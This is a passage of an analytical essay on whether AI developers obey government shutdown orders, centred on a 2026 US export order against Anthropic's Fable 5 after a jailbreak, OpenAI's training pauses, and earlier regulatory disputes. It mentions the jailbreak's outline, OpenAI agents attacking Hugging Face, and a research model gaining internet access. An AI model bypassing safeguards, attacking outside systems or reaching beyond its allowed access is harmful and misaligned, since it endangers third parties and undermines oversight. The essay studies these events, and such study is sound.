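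It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the finding. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials about Fable. A White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings.

Amazon spoke up even though it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. But it also sells its own AI models, so it was not a neutral examiner.

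On Friday morning Bessent met other senior officials about the model. Anthropic's side says the first demand came at 1 p.m. Eastern, when officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". Amodei then joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Citing Politico, Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

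*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the 90-minute deadline came with the export order. Axios puts the deadline before the order, as do Herrera and Nolan. Their sequence fits the times better, because the deadline would have run out at about 2:30 and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order reached the company at 5:21.

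The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the real goal was to block Americans as well. That is plausible, since officials had spent the afternoon asking Anthropic to take the models down altogether.

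### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, gave the administration's version the next day. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). Other officials called the order "a last resort" (Politico, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

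A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The source said that officials demanded in the first call that Anthropic pull Fable but gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic calls "absolutely false".

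Both versions agree that officials wanted the models offline and that Anthropic kept them running until the order came. It is much less certain that Anthropic refused to repair the flaw. Ninety minutes is too short to retrain a safeguard, and it is hard to fix a problem nobody has described. Still, Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and the company could have paused Fable for a weekend while it investigated. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

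### A minor bypass or a loose cyberweapon

Sacks argued that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. Anthropic had described Mythos as exceptionally dangerous, so officials were partly taking the company at its word. They may also have had a reason they did not disclose. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on anonymous sources, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

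Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had only got Fable to find a few minor, known software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

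Most outside experts who commented publicly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who had advised on international export rules for such technology, read the Amazon research and called the controls "heavy handed" and "misguided" (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. These experts are not disinterested, since Moussouris got her copy of the research from Anthropic and people who defend networks want access to strong models. But anyone with access to the other models could repeat Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing center, CAISI, later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

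Judging by the published evidence, the flaw was minor. But officials could not have been sure of that on Friday afternoon, and a narrow jailbreak sometimes leads to a wider one. A request for a few days' pause while someone checked would have been easier to defend than a 90-minute ultimatum given without reasons.

### Export law as an off switch

No law let the Commerce Department recall an unsafe AI model, so it used export controls. Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a license if an export might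 reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

Neither fits well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The order also treated using the model as exporting it, though when a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the customer receives an answer and the model's files stay on the computers that run it. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access.

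The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and still finds the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the flaw, and what it would have to do to get the models back (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Five days later a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after that.

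The export order had a weak legal basis, and Anthropic might well have beaten it in court. Anthropic still obeyed it that evening, because a company that defies an export order and then loses its case can face prosecution.

### Eighteen days offline

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's engineers were in Washington. Herrera and Nolan reported that talks had stalled by Tuesday. On the evening of 18 June, they reported that it was still unclear how the models would come back, though some web pages say that Fable returned that day.

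On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Restoring this version first makes more sense if officials mainly cared about who was using the model than if they thought the danger lay in its abilities.

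Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it blocked harmless coding requests more often too. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

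The reasons for the reversal are not very clear. Lutnick cites a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that several outlets instead credited industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but that officials had not confirmed this.

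Anthropic declined a request on Friday afternoon and obeyed an order, under protest, that evening. The evidence about the flaw and Anthropic's opinion of it were the same both times. Only the threat of penalties was new, which suggests that the legal force of the demand mattered more to Anthropic than the finding.

Obeying also cost Anthropic little. Only 18 days of sales were at stake, since the reported order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models. The company kept selling its other models, called the affair a misunderstanding and expected Fable back soon. Refusing would have risked prosecution while it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the terms of the earlier formula, L and C were both high, and a company that cared only about money would have made the same choice.

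The episode also doesn't show how a developer would treat a finding it believed. Anthropic complied without consenting. On the night of the shutdown, it said that the government should have the power to block unsafe models through a fair process set by law, and that this process was not one. It later gave government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards as part of the deal that brought Fable back, so the access is not clear evidence of a loser willingly agreeing to take part again.

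### OpenAI's restricted release and its pauses

OpenAI accepted a similar request two weeks after the order against Anthropic. On 26 June it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes the company as saying this should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI also said the model was below the company's risk threshold, so its own rules did not require the limit. It released the model more widely in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

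After the Fable order, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House", and that reluctance may explain OpenAI's answer. OpenAI also said a staged release was sensible for a model with stronger hacking skills, and it may have believed that.

OpenAI has stopped work several times without a government request. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that tests before its internal release had missed. In August, OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

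On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company used the time to secure its research systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

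OpenAI also adopted a stopping rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Uncertainty is therefore enough to stop the work, whereas Fable 5 kept running during the dispute over it. The two cases also differ in that OpenAI wrote its own rule and can change it.

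OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections.

The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes that pause. The company also withdrew a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

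These pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since its rivals could keep training. But OpenAI decided when each pause began, what counted as a repair and when work could restart. It stopped because it saw a problem itself, so the pauses are weak evidence of what it would do if an outsider failed a model that it considered safe.

### Uber, Cruise, ChatGPT in Italy and Clearview

Older disputes involved less powerful systems, but some of them put companies under more pressure.

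Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without the $150 state permit for testing them. It argued that the law did not apply because a person behind the wheel supervised each car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told Uber to stop the same day, and the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, threatened to sue. Uber kept operating the cars until the department revoked the registrations of all 16 on 21 December.

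California's order stopped Uber's self-driving tests in the state, but Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where the rules were looser and the governor welcomed them. Uber got its California permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving business. An AI developer could similarly move a training run to a data center abroad.

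Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost much more. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October the same California department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, in part by not at first showing it the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. It stopped its driverless cars in San Francisco at once and in the rest of the country two days later, although the order applied only in California.

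Cruise obeyed the order to stop, but it was not honest with the people judging its cars. In November 2024 it admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report about the crash. General Motors left the robotaxi business the following month and merged what remained of Cruise into its own operations.

OpenAI's first dispute of this kind began on 31 March 2023, when the Italian data protection authority announced an urgent order against ChatGPT. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model and no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users that day. It restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and an age check. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

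Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells a tool that identifies faces. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it about €96 million in total between 2022 and 2024 and told it to stop collecting their residents' pictures. Clearview replied that EU law did not apply because it had no offices or customers in the European Union, and it called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

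In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying the company was still ignoring the European authorities. A criminal case could give Europe some power over the managers, who otherwise have nothing to lose there, by restricting where they can travel.

Clearview behaved differently in the United States, where courts could enforce orders against its business. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit that civil liberties groups had brought under an Illinois privacy law, and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide.

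### Does reach predict compliance?

The two Clearview disputes suggest that a company complies if the authority can take away something the company needs, such as permits, customers or its managers' freedom.

| Case | What the authority could reach | Had it used that power? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, first week | Car registrations | No | Kept driving |
| Uber, from 21 December 2016 | Car registrations | Yes | Stopped in California |
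| Cruise, 2023 | Driverless permits | Yes | Stopped nationwide |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italian users and fines | Yes | Stopped, then changed the service |
| Clearview, European fines | Almost nothing | Yes, with little effect | Rejected them |
| Clearview, Illinois lawsuit | American sales | Yes | Settled |
| Anthropic, request of 12 June 2026 | Foreign sales, prosecution | No | Left the models running |
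| Anthropic, order of 12 June 2026 | Foreign sales, prosecution | Yes | Shut the models down |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Foreign sales, prosecution | Yes, against Anthropic | Limited the release |

The rule fits seven of the nine rows. The exceptions are Uber's first week and Anthropic's Friday afternoon, when the company carried on even though the authority had leverage over it. In both cases officials had asked or threatened but had not yet acted. Uber and Anthropic may have doubted that officials would act, or thought the law was on their side.

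A better rule might be that companies comply once the authority has used its power over them, or over a competitor recently enough for them to notice. This rule fits all nine rows, but such a fit is easy to get by adding a condition after seeing the results, and the next case could contradict it.

The nine rows also come from only five companies, and some disputes take up two rows, one for each stage. A bigger problem is that these disputes are well known because they became public fights. Most companies that receive a regulator's letter probably comply, and nobody writes about them. A company that secretly ignored an order would also be missing from the table. The table therefore gives almost no evidence of how often companies comply in general.

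Most of the companies that complied could also expect to resume what they had stopped, or could continue it elsewhere. Anthropic's models returned within three weeks and ChatGPT within a month, and Uber could keep testing in Arizona. Cruise is the best evidence that a company will stop when the loss may be permanent, but its cars drove on public streets, where police and bystanders could see whether it had obeyed. A developer that kept running a forbidden model in its own data center would be much harder to catch.
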